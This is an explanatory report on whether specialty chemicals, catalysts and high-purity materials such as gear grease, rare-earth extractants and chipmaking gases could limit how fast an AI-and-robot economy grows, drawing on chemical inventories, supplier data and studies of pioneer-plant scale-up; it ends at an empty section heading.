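# Specialty chemicals, catalysts and high-purity materials, and how fast a robot economy could make more of them

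## What these inputs are and why a robot economy would need them

Factories use small amounts of thousands of chemical products, such as greases, glues, coatings, catalysts, gases, and unusually pure solids and liquids. These products account for little of a machine's cost, but nobody can build or run the machine without them, and many come from only a few plants. They matter to forecasts about a robot economy, in which AI and robots do nearly all the work, including building more robots and factories. Recent estimates suggest that such an economy would double its output or capacity in about a year or less, which is less time than many chemical plants take to build.

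### The chemical products in one robot joint

A robot joint is mostly metal. Each joint unit in the open-source research humanoid described in *AGILOped* (2025) combines a brushless motor, a planetary gearbox, a position sensor and a motor controller. Each joint in the two-armed robot described in *AthenaZero* (2026) has a motor, a low-ratio gear set and a crossed-roller bearing, with the drive electronics in the torso.

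The gears and bearings run in grease. Harmonic Drive, which makes a compact gear common in robot arms, offers proprietary greases that it formulated for its own gears over decades (*Harmonic Grease® Gear Grease*). The grease wears out, so in a manual for two series of small robots with gears of this type, Yamaha tells owners to have it replaced every 150 million turns of the gear's input, a job that means taking each axis apart. If the input averaged 1,000 turns a minute, a robot working day and night would need new grease after about fifteen weeks.

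Inside the motor, a film of enamel a few hundredths of a millimetre thick covers the copper wire. If the film fails, neighbouring turns of the coil touch and the motor shorts out. An adhesive, often an epoxy, holds the magnets on the rotor. The enamel and the adhesive both have to withstand heat. The coil in one range of motors for robot joints can reach 155 °C, according to Alden's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*.

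Other chemical products never enter the robot but are needed to make its parts. The strongest motor magnets consist of iron, boron and the rare-earth metals neodymium and praseodymium, with a little dysprosium so that they keep their magnetism when hot. Alden estimates that one humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets, including 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. The dysprosium figure assumes a magnet grade, because robot makers do not disclose theirs. Rare earths occur together in ore and are hard to separate because they behave so alike. Refiners use extractants, oily liquids that draw some of the elements out of a water solution slightly more readily than others, and repeat the step through long rows of tanks. In Announcement No. 56 of 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce listed five of these extractants for export control, including two organophosphorus compounds with the trade codes P507 and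 P204.

The chip in the motor controller needs its own set of chemicals. Chipmakers coat a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and shine light through a mask to print the circuit pattern. They use gases to lay down thin films on the wafer and to etch material away. Each chip needs only tiny amounts of these materials, but a contaminated batch can ruin every wafer it touches.

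### Kinds of chemical product

Producers sell commodity chemicals, such as ammonia and ethylene, in bulk to a common specification, so a buyer can use any producer that meets it. Firms make specialty chemicals, such as gear grease, in smaller amounts, and customers buy them for what they do in a particular use. A gear maker may approve one grease and reject another that contains nearly the same oil and differs only in a few additives.

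The remaining terms describe what a product does or how clean it is, and they overlap with the first two:

- A catalyst speeds a reaction without being used up by it, though it slowly loses activity. A plant needs its full charge of catalyst before it can start.
- A lubricant separates moving surfaces and so reduces friction and wear. Grease is a lubricating oil that a thickener holds in place.
- An adhesive goes on as a liquid, paste or film, then sets and holds two parts together.
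- A high-purity material is one whose value lies in what it does not contain. Engineers count purity in nines: 99.9999% is six nines, or one part per million of impurity, and each further nine means removing nine-tenths of the impurity that is left.

One substance can fall into several categories. Ammonia for fertilizer is a commodity, but to sell ammonia for making chips, a supplier has to purify it, store it in special cylinders and prove to the customer what is in it.

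### Process plants and assembly lines

A process plant changes materials by reaction, separation or purification, whereas an assembly plant joins parts. Process plants run either in batches or continuously. In batch production, operators fill a vessel, hold it at a set temperature for a set time, empty it and clean it. Most greases, adhesives and other specialty chemicals come from batch plants, where the same vessel can make different products in turn. In continuous production, raw material flows in at one end and product flows out at the other, often for a year or more between shutdowns. Continuous production suits large volumes of a single product.

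Production itself can be very quick. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, Damon Binder puts the production cycle in oil refining, petrochemicals and nitrogen fertilizer at a few hours to a day. Most manufacturing takes one to three weeks. For a continuous process, getting the plant takes longer than making the product.

Temperatures, pressures, flows and time in the vessel determine what a process plant makes. If a reaction needs two hours and the tank holds 10 cubic metres, the plant can process 5 cubic metres an hour. If the operators double the flow, the material spends only one hour in the tank and comes out partly reacted. Extra workers or robots do not help, because more output takes a larger vessel, a second vessel, or a change in the chemistry, such as a better catalyst. On an assembly line, by contrast, the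 speed of the workers or robots often limits output, so more or faster ones raise it directly.

A process plant also usually has to be complete before it can make anything, whereas a firm can open an assembly plant with half its stations in place by buying in the missing sub-assemblies and doing some steps by hand. A typical ammonia plant makes hydrogen from natural gas, cleans it, mixes it with nitrogen, compresses the mixture to more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure and passes it over an iron catalyst. Only a fraction of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant must condense the ammonia by cooling and recycle the rest. Without the compressor, the rest of the plant can't be used. Firms can reduce this problem by building several smaller units side by side, but each unit still has to be complete, and small units usually cost more per tonne.

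A plant's build delay is the time from committing resources to it until it adds to output. The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test, clean, fill and start the finished plant until it makes saleable product. Customers may then want to run their own tests before they accept a material or a new source of it, which the industry calls qualification. A pioneer plant is the first to use a new process at commercial scale, which adds further risk.

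### Estimates of how fast a robot economy could grow

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates that robots could at first double in number in about a year, assuming today's physical technology and cheap, plentiful AI to direct the machines. One calculation starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. At that rate, capital used only to reproduce itself would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. The other calculation starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories and of building them quickly raises the figure to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one. Forethought published the paper as a rough research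 note. Its main text gives "on the order of a year", but its appendix concludes with "a few years".

Binder's calculation is far more detailed. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables for 398 industries, which show what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment and building it needs. From these, Binder computes how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested all their output. The calculation keeps present production methods but replaces workers with $30,000 robots and data centres, and it allows for poorer ores, more expensive energy and building delays. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year if plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and 0.95 if no machine ever stops. Doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate, so output would double in 1.2 years in the first case and about nine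 months in the second. People would also want to consume some of the output. If half were reinvested, output would double every 20 months, as Binder wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, but only to ones that exist or once existed. Binder removes offices and other things that factories need only because people work there, brings average plants closer to the best ones, replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and uses more labour and less machinery. A further calculation lets some industries return to the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972 or 1987, which tied up less capital. The central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. Binder is most confident about removing the offices. The limits on how far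 equipment can be cheapened are estimates by the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements.

All these figures are for an economy that already has AI able to do human work, and none of Binder's includes new production technology. Two features bear on chemicals in particular. Part of the speed in Binder's first calculation comes from longer working hours: moving from today's hours to round-the-clock staffing raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79 before delays and resource costs. A continuous chemical plant already runs day and night and has little of this to give. And when Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar, wants to show how fast a large factory can go up, the example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, built in 168 days. That is an assembly plant. (Binder's third part does add separate commissioning delays for chemicals and other process industries.)

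The claim under test is that specialty chemicals, catalysts and high-purity materials would hold a robot economy to a slower pace than these estimates.

### Two opposing expectations

A missing gram of an irreplaceable chemical can probably stop a factory. A robot with no grease in its gears or no dysprosium in its magnets is far less useful than a complete one, even though little is missing, and buying more steel does not help. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Elon Musk said that the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid, as Jin reported for Reuters, and McKenna (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the company might wait six months or more for a licence. Before the restrictions, the United States imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium, which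 does the same job, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. But it imported large amounts of finished magnets from China, which makes 94% of the world's supply of the main type.

A licence rule is a political obstacle that a government can lift in a day, and China has already paused its controls on extractants. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*, the pause was to end on November 10, 2026, while the licensing of dysprosium and terbium stayed in force. China then extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for the extractant rule now lists the rule as taking effect the next day. The Optimus case is therefore good evidence that small inputs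 can hold up production, but weaker evidence that the world could not make enough of them. It is evidence about capacity only for a country that has to replace the Chinese plants with its own.

Some inputs are also hard to expand at any price. Producers obtain by-products only while making something else, so a by-product's own price hardly affects its output. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, and its supply cannot grow independently of those mines, Binder notes in an appendix to *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part of the series.

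The other expectation is that these inputs are a small part of output and that a fast-growing economy can expand them ahead of need. In Binder's model, the dominant industries are construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics; chemicals are not among them. If an input takes one-thousandth of all investment, building five times the necessary capacity adds only four-thousandths to the total. Users can also reduce how much they need. Alden points out that ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, would work in most robot joints if the motors were about 30% heavier, and that higher gear ratios allow smaller magnets. Today's electric-car industry uses as much heavy rare earth in a year as 26 million humanoids would need.

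By Alden's figures, making ten million robots a year would take about 12% of the present supply of heavy rare earths. If robot production then doubled every year, it would need nearly all of that supply after three years, so supply would soon have to grow too.

A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* argued that chip factories could become the bottleneck because of their long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital and that a larger industry can make up for longer lead times, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. The method can miss such a bottleneck because its tables count each industry in dollars. When a chemical sector doubles, the model assumes that output of every product in it has doubled, including any product made at a single plant.

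The disagreement is therefore more about time than cost, since both sides can accept that the inputs are cheap and that some are indispensable. If demand doubles every year and a plant takes three years to build, producers must commit now to capacity for eight times today's demand. They can do that if they know which products will be needed and already have a process that works.

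## How many chemicals industry uses and why few firms make each one

To build plants ahead of demand, producers would have to know which chemicals a robot economy needs. Governments keep lists of the chemicals that firms make and import, but the totals range from fewer than 9,000 to more than 350,000 because each list counts something different. The lists are a poor guide to which chemicals are essential, but they are better evidence of how small most chemical markets are and how few sites supply them.

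### What the inventories count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which does not cover substances used only in drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. In August 2025 the inventory contained 86,862 substances, of which EPA classed 42,578 as active, meaning in use in US commerce. Under EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule*, a substance is active if companies reported making, importing or processing it in the ten years to June 2016, or have notified the agency since. The active count can therefore include chemicals that nobody has made since 2007.

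Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company must register each substance that it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, 13,620 companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* gives a later count of 22,459 substances. Companies do not have to register polymers, which include most plastics, or the active ingredients of pesticides and medicines.

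A third count comes from Chemical Data Reporting, a US program in which companies report every four years how much of each chemical they made or imported. Companies usually have to report a chemical if one site made or imported at least 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of it in a year. In the 2020 cycle, 5,237 sites reported 8,649 chemicals, according to EPA's *Overview of the 2020 CDR National Review*. The total was similar in earlier cycles, at 7,970 in 2012 and 8,707 in 2016, according to EPA's *Access Chemical Data Reporting Data*. EPA released data from the 2024 cycle in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Updates Public Data on Chemicals Made in, Imported Into US* (2026).

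The largest figure comes from a worldwide count in *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution*. Wang and colleagues (2020) merged 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use. They matched entries by registry number where they could and removed duplicates, as ChemistryViews' *Understanding Chemical Pollution Across Regions* describes. But companies had kept the identities of over 50,000 entries confidential, and up to 70,000 more had ambiguous descriptions, so some duplicates probably remain. Many entries are mixtures rather than single compounds. Lai, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns*, report more than 70,000 complex mixtures of unknown or variable composition in production and use.

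Gregory Bond, a consultant, challenged the 350,000 figure in *How Do We Calculate the Number of Chemicals in Use*, on the website of the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), an industry body. He estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals are on the world market. According to ICCA's *Debunking the Myths*, that estimate covers only chemicals that someone has made or processed at more than one tonne a year in the past ten years. Both figures can be right, because a register also includes chemicals that firms have stopped making or never made in quantity. Only about half the entries in the US inventory are active, even by the inventory's loose test. The industry has an interest in a low number, but its definition is more relevant to production.

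### Why a robot economy needs a different count

The inventories list substances rather than the products that a robot economy's factories cannot do without. Ammonia has one entry, whether it is used for fertilizer or chips. Gear grease has no entry because it is a blend, so only its ingredients are listed. US reporting also leaves out polymers and chemicals imported inside finished articles, such as the enamel on a motor's wire.

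In other ways the lists are too long, because they include chemicals a robot factory can do without. EPA's *2006 Inventory Update Reporting* (2008), which analyses an earlier round of the same US reporting, sorts about 2,800 organic chemicals by industrial use. Companies reported 272 as lubricants, 184 as adhesives and binders, 32 as photosensitive chemicals and 104 as odour agents, which a robot factory doesn't need. The largest group, 1,333 chemicals, consists of intermediates, which firms turn into other chemicals. No robot contains them, but a missing intermediate stops production of whatever is made from it. None of the inventories shows which chemicals have an acceptable substitute, so nobody can tell from them how many are indispensable.

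The number of indispensable products matters because each one could run short. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running short in a given year, independently of the others. An economy that needs 1,000 such products has a 37% chance of getting through the year without a shortage, and one that needs 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Stocks and substitutes can keep a shortage from stopping anything important, but an economy with thousands of essential inputs will probably have several shortages a year.

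The work of expanding supply grows more slowly than the number of chemicals, though. The average site in the 2020 US data reported about eight chemicals, so a firm that copies a batch plant may add capacity for several at once.

### How output is spread across chemicals and sites

Most chemicals have tiny markets. In 2019 the average reported chemical had a US volume of 835 million pounds, made and imported together, but the median was only 393,162 pounds, according to EPA's *2020 CDR Chemical Data Summary for the 2019 Reporting Year* (2023). That median is about 178 tonnes, or nine truckloads, for the whole country in a year. (It is a little low, because companies also had to report chemicals that passed the threshold in 2016, 2017 or 2018 but not in 2019.)

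A few chemicals made in very large volumes raise the average. The top 50 make up almost 64% of the total volume, according to EPA's *Chemical Production Data*. The largest is a liquor that paper mills use to pulp wood, and the next eight come from oil refineries. Worldwide, about 6,000 chemicals account for more than 99% of volume, according to ICCA's *Information Management and Sharing for the Sound Management of Industrial Chemicals* (2020). If 40,000 to 60,000 are on the market, the other 34,000 or more make up less than 1% of volume. Tonnage is a bad guide to importance, because many of the products that worry forecasters, such as photoresist ingredients and some rare-earth extractants, probably belong to this last group.

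The best US figures on the number of suppliers date from 2005 and cover 6,200 chemicals. Of these, 51% had one reporting site, 18% had two, 9% had three, 16% had four to ten and 6% had more. EPA concluded that most chemicals in US commerce have few sources. The chemicals reported by many sites are mostly bulk products. In the 2020 reporting cycle, 267 sites reported ethanol, 175 reported sulfuric acid and 128 reported ammonia.

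A chemical with only one reporting site may have other producers that operate abroad, fall below the 25,000-pound threshold or qualify for the exemption for small manufacturers. Some chemicals have a single site because the firm that makes them uses them as intermediates in the same works. The figures can also understate concentration, because a "site" may be the office that controls an import, and three reporting sites may all buy from one foreign plant. The 2005 data therefore cannot show how many chemicals have a single source worldwide.

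European data also show few companies per chemical. For the 2018 REACH deadline, which applied to amounts between 1 and 100 tonnes a year, companies completed 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). That is an average of about three companies per substance, including importers.

### Markets smaller than one plant

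The simplest reason a chemical has few producers is that the market cannot keep more of them busy. Large process plants are cheaper per tonne, partly because a tank that holds twice as much needs only about 59% more wall, and partly because a larger plant can run with the same control room and nearly the same crew. A common rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. By that rule, a plant with half the capacity costs 66% as much, or about a third more per tonne of capacity.

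Suppose the smallest economic plant for a chemical makes 3,000 tonnes a year and the market takes 4,000. A second plant would have only 1,000 tonnes to sell and would stand two-thirds idle, so the first owner is more likely to enlarge the existing plant than a competitor is to build another. If demand doubles every year, it will grow tenfold to 40,000 tonnes in about three years and four months, enough to keep thirteen plants of the smallest economic size running at full capacity.

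This kind of growth also makes supply safer. With thirteen equal plants, one accident would remove about 8% of output, whereas today it might remove nearly all of it. In March 2012, a fire in Marl, Germany, stopped an Evonik plant that made a raw material for nylon-12. Carmakers, who use this plastic in fuel and brake lines, had to search for substitutes.

Even with room for thirteen plants, owners might build only four, of 10,000 tonnes each, to save money, and one company might own them all. Chemicals made in very small amounts would also take longer to reach the point where they could support several plants. A chemical at the US median of 178 tonnes would have to grow seventeenfold, or just over four doublings, to fill a single 3,000-tonne plant. Firms make many such chemicals in shared batch vessels, where a run of a few tonnes can be profitable. As demand grew, they would first make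 the chemical on more days in the shared vessel and later give it a vessel of its own.

### Approval costs, secret methods and permits

A customer who wants a second supplier has to pay to test that supplier's product, which is rarely worth it for small purchases. In an invented example, testing costs $200,000, the customer spends $50,000 a year on the material, and a rival offers it for 10% less. Switching would save the customer $5,000 a year, so it would take 40 years to recover the cost of testing. If purchases grew a hundredfold and testing cost the same, it would take less than five months. Growth therefore removes most of the financial obstacle, but the tests still take just as long to run.

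Know-how lasts longer than a patent. A patent may disclose what a product contains, but the producer usually keeps secret much of what makes production reliable, such as the order of mixing, the rate of heating or which impurity in a raw material spoils a batch. Companies often withhold even basic facts. In the 2005 reports, they claimed confidentiality for 32% of the figures on domestic production volume. A newcomer has to rediscover the method, buy it or hire people who know it. A bigger market makes that effort more rewarding, and capable AI might make it cheaper, but producers can still keep their methods secret as the market grows.

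Secrecy affects competition more than output, because a company that already has a working process can build ten more plants without sharing the process with other firms. Secrecy limits growth if that company declines to expand, or if a country cut off from its supplier has to start from nothing. The extractant controls described earlier create the second risk.

Permit requirements favour existing producers. Making many specialty chemicals involves toxic, flammable or corrosive intermediates, and it is often easier to expand a plant that already handles them than to get a permit for a new one. Paperwork also adds a fixed cost for each entrant. Under the EU's REACH regulation, every company must submit its own registration, although companies share data on the same substance. In the United States, a firm that wants to make a chemical not yet on the national inventory must first notify the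 government, so a new substitute can face a review that the old product does not.

PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds used in seals, greases and chipmaking, face both regulation and small markets. In the 2020 reporting cycle, only 57 US sites reported any PFAS. Those sites reported 180 different ones, with a median volume of 45,500 pounds, or 21 tonnes. These data don't show how much of the shortage of producers is due to regulation and how much to small volumes. Growth would spread the cost of paperwork over more tonnes, but the chemicals would remain hazardous, and emissions from additional plants could strengthen the case for tighter limits. A government can speed up permits if it is willing to accept the risk or can require plants that contain it better.

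### By-product supply

By-product supply can limit output even when there are many producers, because the main product determines how much material they process. The maximum supply of the by-product is the tonnes of main product made, times the amount of by-product that comes with each tonne, times the share that producers recover.

In an invented example, refiners produce a million tonnes of a metal a year, and each tonne comes with 100 grams of a rarer element, or 100 tonnes in total. If they recover 40% of the element, they sell 40 tonnes. The main metal sells for $10,000 a tonne and the rare element for $200 a kilogram, so the element could add at most $20 to the revenue from each tonne of metal. If the element's price doubles, refiners might install equipment to recover more, but no one will open a mine for an extra $20 on a $10,000 product. Supply can therefore rise from 40 tonnes to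 at most 100, a factor of 2.5, unless output of the main metal grows.

Coal ash shows that having many sources does not solve the problem. Power stations produce fly ash when they burn coal, and builders use it in cement and concrete. In the 2020 US data it had more reporting sites than any other chemical, 295 of them. Yet the reported volume was between 40 and 50 billion pounds in 2019, against 100 to 105 billion in 2005. US power companies had cut their coal burning by about half over that period, for reasons that had nothing to do with the demand for ash. (Changes in the reporting rules may account for part of the drop.)

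Cobalt depends in this way on copper and nickel, iridium (a catalyst metal) on platinum, and helium on natural gas. If every industry doubles each year, so does every by-product, so none would fall behind in Binder's first calculation, where all industries grow at the same rate. By-products can run short when the mix of output shifts. Suppose that robots need the rare element above, and demand for it doubles every year while output of the main metal doubles only every two years. Better recovery would cover the gap for about two years and eight months. After that, users would have to open mines for the element alone, at a much higher price, or learn to use less of it in each robot.

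## From a laboratory recipe to a first working plant

Using less of a scarce element often means making a material that nobody has yet made in quantity, such as a different magnet alloy. A firm or country that cannot learn an existing producer's secret method faces almost the same task. Both have to turn a recipe that works in a flask into a plant that runs for months, which has usually taken years. A producer that copies its own running plant skips most of this work, so the delay mainly affects new materials and new producers.

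### The stages of development

Work starts in a laboratory, where chemists make a few grams of the product at a time, usually from pure ingredients. If the results are good, engineers may build a process development unit, which tests some of the steps on a larger scale, or a pilot plant, which is a small version of the whole process. A pilot plant makes some product, but engineers build it to learn how much heat each step releases, which by-products form and which metals resist corrosion. Some firms then build a demonstration plant, which has to run for a long time on ordinary raw materials, before they commit to the pioneer plant.

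The most complete figures on timing are old. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on records of 44 North American plants, nearly all from the 1970s. The US Department of Energy paid for the study, done at the research institute RAND, to find out what synthetic-fuel plants would really cost.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Range (months) |
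|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition (choosing the site, layout and main equipment) | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering design | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

The averages add up to seven and a half years. Actual projects took less time than that because construction usually began before the design was half finished. But the sample included a few standard plants that needed no research, which lowers the first average.

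Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that advises companies on large projects. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) gives IPA's figures for chemical development facilities. A pilot plant that includes every step has a median cost of $15 million, takes an average of 29 months from early planning to the end of start-up, and supplies the essential data 70% of the time. A process development unit costs about half as much but takes 28 months and supplies the data only 40% of the time. A firm that tries the cheaper unit first, and builds a pilot plant only if that unit doesn't supply the data, will take 45 months on average, against 29 for going straight to the pilot plant. It will also spend slightly more money, but it gets two chances to obtain the data.

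Some processes need neither. One development in IPA's records went successfully from the bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, but only two steps were new and the plant handled only liquids and gases. Batch processes are also easier to correct, Merrow notes, because operators can adjust reaction time and heating after the plant is built. Since most specialty chemicals come from batch plants, many of them should be quicker to develop than the RAND averages.

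### Why results change with size

A reaction makes heat throughout the liquid, but the heat leaves through the wall. If a vessel becomes ten times wider and taller, its volume grows a thousandfold but its wall area only a hundredfold, so each litre has a tenth as much wall to cool it. The table shows the effect for a cylinder as tall as it is wide, with a reaction that releases 50 watts a litre. The figures are based on a wall that passes 300 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference between the contents and the coolant.

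| | Laboratory vessel | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height | 10 cm | 1 m |
| Volume | 0.79 litres | 785 litres |
| Area of side wall | 0.031 m² | 3.1 m² |
| Heat released | 39 watts | 39 kilowatts |
| Coolant must be colder than the contents by | 4 °C | 42 °C |

If the reaction runs at 60 °C, the small vessel needs coolant at 56 °C and the large one needs it at 18 °C. A vessel ten times wider again would need coolant over 400 °C colder than the reaction, which is impossible. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so if cooling falls slightly behind, the contents get hotter, react faster and may burst the vessel. Engineers can put cooling coils inside the vessel, pump the contents through a separate cooler, or add one ingredient slowly. But slow addition reduces output, and all three change the conditions under which the chemists got their result.

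Mixing gets slower as well. In a turbulent liquid, a stirrer needs about the same number of turns to mix a large tank as a small one, so it must turn just as fast to mix the large tank as quickly. But at a given speed, the power a stirrer draws rises with the fifth power of its width. A tank holding 1,000 times as much liquid as the laboratory vessel would need 100,000 times the power to mix as quickly. If the plant instead uses the same power per litre, mixing takes 4.6 times as long. Until mixing is complete, the liquid has too much of an ingredient near the inlet and too little elsewhere, and unwanted by-products can form.

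Impurities can cause problems that take weeks to appear. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of raw material a day, and 0.1% of it is an impurity that neither reacts nor leaves with the product. The plant recycles unreacted material through a loop that holds 60 tonnes, and the operators bleed off 3 tonnes a day to limit the buildup of the impurity. After one day the loop contains about 0.17% impurity. The level keeps rising for about two months and settles near 3.3%, which is 33 times the level in the raw material and may be enough to corrode a pipe or spoil a catalyst. An engineer who suspects the impurity can add 3.3% of it to a test batch and see much of the effect in a day, but the effect of an impurity that nobody suspects will appear only in a long run with the real raw material.

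Merrow describes a company that planned to recycle one type of plastic and skipped the pilot plant because the chemistry had worked so well at the bench. But the bench reactor had run on simulated waste. Real waste plastic contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and the process could not tolerate one of the contaminants. The company discovered this halfway through the commercial project and had to stop and build a pilot plant.

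Processes that handle solids are even harder to scale up, because a small crusher may produce a different mix of particle sizes from a large one. A pilot plant for ore may therefore have to be a tenth the size of the real plant to give useful results.

A firm can avoid part of the problem by running many small vessels side by side. By the rule that cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6, a thousand small vessels cost about 16 times as much as one vessel with the same total capacity, and ten medium-sized ones cost 2.5 times as much. That would be too expensive for fertilizer, but the extra cost might hardly matter for an additive of which each robot needs a few grams, especially if robots tended the vessels. Small vessels don't solve the problem of impure raw materials.

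### How pioneer plants have performed

The 34 companies in the RAND study chose which plants to offer. Merrow and colleagues asked for plants with some new technology and told the companies not to pick a plant just because it had gone badly. The researchers collected about 400 facts on each plant and used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same.

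They first compared 106 cost estimates for 40 plants with what the plants finally cost. Estimates from the research stage averaged 49% of the final cost, and even those from the end of the design stage averaged 93%. These figures already leave out inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The factors below explained 83% of the variation in accuracy:

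- For every 10% of the budget that went on steps new to commercial use, the estimate fell by 3 percentage points as a share of the final cost.
- Each process step in the plant, new or old, took off about 1 point.
- Each point on a 0-to-5 scale of trouble with impurities during development took off 2 points.
- Each point on a 2-to-8 scale of how vaguely the company had defined the project took off 4 points, or 6 if the process was still in research.
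- Estimates that covered items such as land and the first load of catalyst were more accurate.

For a robot economy, output matters more than cost. The study was able to compare the output of 43 plants in months 7 to 12 after start-up with the output they were designed for. On average, they produced 72% of it. Just over half the plants missed the usual target of 85%, and nearly a quarter produced less than half their designed output. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the rest averaged 66%.

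The regression for output, with rounded coefficients, is

output (%) = 86 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 18*S*

where *N* is the number of new steps and *W* is trouble with waste handling during development, on a 0-to-5 scale. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. *B* is the percentage of the heat and material balances that engineers could take from earlier plants. These balances are the accounts of what enters and leaves each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. A liquids plant with two new steps, half its balances known and a waste score of 2 should reach 75%. The same plant processing solids should reach 57%. If engineers knew all the balances for the liquids plant, the figure would rise to about 91%. Once the regression had allowed for these factors, neither the size of the plant nor its total number of steps made any difference.

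The equation accounts for 90% of the variation, but that probably overstates how well it predicts. The researchers chose four factors out of dozens to fit 43 plants, and they did not test the equation on plants outside the sample. Company engineers scored the waste problems, and most of them must have known by then how the plant had turned out. The simple averages are safer evidence, and they support the same conclusion. The 15 solids plants averaged 49%, and the other 28 averaged 84%.

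Later data show effects in the same direction, but smaller ones for liquids and gases. IPA's database has nearly 1,300 projects with some new technology. In the second six months, according to Merrow, each new step reduces output by 2.6% in plants that process liquids and gases, and by nearly 8% in plants fed with a uniform solid. With three new steps and a mixed solid such as ore or municipal waste, output is less than half of the plan, and reaching steady operation takes over a year. Joining proven steps in a new combination reduces capacity by 4.7% per new link and adds half a month to start-up. RAND had found no clear effect from new combinations.

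The effect per step is probably smaller because the projects are less novel. Only about 4% of the innovative projects in IPA's database use substantially or entirely new processes. The two sources share an author, whose firm sells advice on avoiding these problems. Other evidence on start-ups is patchier. Lager (2012) cites a 1966 study by Baloff in which start-ups took 2 to 42 months, and a study by McNulty of 41 metal-extraction plants, many of which did so badly that Lager calls the results "scary".

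If pioneer plants average two-thirds of their intended output, an economy that needs the output quickly can build 50% more capacity to make up the shortfall. This is affordable for chemicals that account for a tiny share of total investment. But identical plants share the same flaws, so if one never works, its copies won't either. It is safer to spend the extra money on building several different designs at once, preferably small ones, and then copy whichever works.

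### How AI speeds up the search for recipes

In an automated, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the software chooses each experiment based on what is known so far, including the results of the previous ones. Researchers have applied the method to catalysts, product formulas and process development as well as to new compounds.

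The best-known early example is the A-Lab, which in 2023 made about forty inorganic compounds from powders in 17 days, according to *Materials Informatics* (2026). Its builders presented them as new materials. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, objected that the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify compounds, and that the products were known compounds or disordered forms of them. The paper's original title ended in "novel materials", but *Self-Building Labs* (2026) lists it with "inorganic materials" instead. The argument was about whether anyone had properly checked the products; few people doubted that the robots could mix and heat powders.

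Automated laboratories have since taken on harder chemistry. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes one that uses language models to help plan and interpret experiments on lithium halide spinels, solids that conduct lithium ions. Most automated laboratories had avoided these compounds because they spoil in air. In *inverse design*, researchers specify the property they want and a model proposes a recipe. *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design* (2026) applies this to coatings that cool a surface by radiating its heat away, using a model trained on imperfect laboratory data.

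In December 2026, Google DeepMind and the company Molecule.one reported that they had invented and confirmed a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days (*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*). The process makes drug-like molecular frameworks, most of which have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. That is much faster than RAND's average of 25 months for research and development, but RAND's figure includes tests on larger equipment, and drug-like molecules are quite different from greases or extractants.

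Two obstacles remain even at the bench. The first is that equipment breaks down and graduate students have to fix it, as in Sisson's report *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). Capable robots could presumably do these repairs. The second is inconsistent data. *Better AI Catalyst Data Speeds Up Carbon to Fuel Shift* (AZoCleantech, 2026) reports that four laboratories had to work together to make catalyst measurements reproducible enough to train an AI model. If laboratories get different results from the same catalyst, a model trained on their data may learn the differences between laboratories along with the chemistry.

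### From a recipe to months of production

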